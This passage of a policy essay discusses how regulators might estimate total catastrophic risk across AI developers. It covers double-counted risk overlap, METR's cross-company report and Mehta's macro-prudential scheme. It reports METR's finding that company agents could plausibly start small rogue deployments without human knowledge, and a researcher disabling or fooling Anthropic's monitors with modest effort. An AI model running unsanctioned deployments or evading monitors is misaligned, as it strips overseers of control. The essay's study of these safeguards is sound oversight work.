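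A company could also state how much its risk overlaps with each rival's. A and B overlap by 10 points, and C overlaps with each of them by 1. A regulator who subtracts these 12 points from the stand-alone sum of 24 gets 12, one point short of the total. The missing point is the one future in which any of the three models would be enough for a catastrophe. The stand-alone sum counts that future three times, and the regulator subtracts it three times instead of twice. Chen found that models all fail together more than twice as often as the correlations between pairs would suggest, so this error could be large.

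A developer doesn't have enough data to estimate on its own how much its risk overlaps with a rival's. Somebody would have to run the same dangerous-capability tests on both models and compare the results. A regulator could ask both companies for their estimates and investigate if they differed, but matching estimates would be weak evidence. Both companies would benefit from exaggerating the overlap, since a larger overlap makes each one's marginal risk look smaller.

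In the last design, an outsider estimates the total risk directly. METR planned a version of this in its *Progress Report* (2025). It would assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI, then combine the results to judge whether the industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the first attempt. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

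METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. This was probably the best independent evidence on the subject at the time, but it isn't an estimate of total risk. It covers one danger at four companies, and because it is in words, nobody could compare it with a numerical limit.

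The four companies could not veto the report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR also allowed redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced these choices. A company with alarming results could have left, and if the most dangerous companies are the most likely to do so, voluntary assessments will make the industry look safer than it is. A public body with the legal power to demand the information could avoid this problem.

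### Proposals for the whole industry

Most recent proposals would regulate each developer or system separately. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much the components of a single AI system, such as its data and hardware, may contribute to that system's risk. In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require a risk report from each large developer every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The agency might also have the power to fine a developer whose models pose a significant risk, or to block its next release. But Anthropic does not ask anyone to estimate the industry's total risk.

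Limits for individual operators can work well in other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. If accidents at different plants are rare and independent, a government can estimate the total risk reasonably well by adding up the plants' risks. It can't do this for AI developers whose risks overlap or depend on each other. *Open Problems* lists measuring the risk that accumulates across the industry as an unsolved problem.

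Somebody would also have to decide how much total risk is acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that governments set that level and that developers prove their models are safe. The developers' own policies offer little help in setting it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 per cent on whether it defined its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. It also marked Google DeepMind down for allowing marginal risk relative to competitors to justify deployment.

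The proposal that comes closest to an industry-wide limit borrows from bank regulation. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that current rules examine individual models and miss risks that build up across companies at the same time. Under Mehta's scheme, developers would send standard reports on the AI systems they use internally to a government coordinator. The reports would cover each system's capabilities, security and testing, along with a measure of how much damage it could do if it were misaligned:

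potential damage = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach each range from zero to one. The coordinator would add up the scores of the most important developers and track how fast the total grew. If it grew quickly, every developer would have to take stronger precautions, such as slower deployment, tighter restrictions on AI agents' tools, or more independent audits. The most important developers would have extra duties at all times.

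Some parts of the scheme would be hard to game. Developers would get credit for the hours experts spent trying to break a model, but an hour with full access to the model's internals would count five times as much as an hour with only its public interface. A company therefore couldn't earn much credit by hiring outsiders and giving them little access. Mehta describes these weights as placeholders and wants to discount hours that repeat earlier tests.

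The sum would be a poor estimate of total risk. It measures potential damage but not the probability of that damage, and it counts ten interchangeable models ten times. Autonomy and reach are also measured relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous, the scores would not change unless the companies also used more compute. Bank surcharges based on market shares have the same weakness.

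Mehta does not propose a maximum for the sum, so the scheme would slow a rapid increase in risk but would not define an acceptable level. It would begin as a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive the reports, and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could evaluate them. Neither has the authority to require developers to report.
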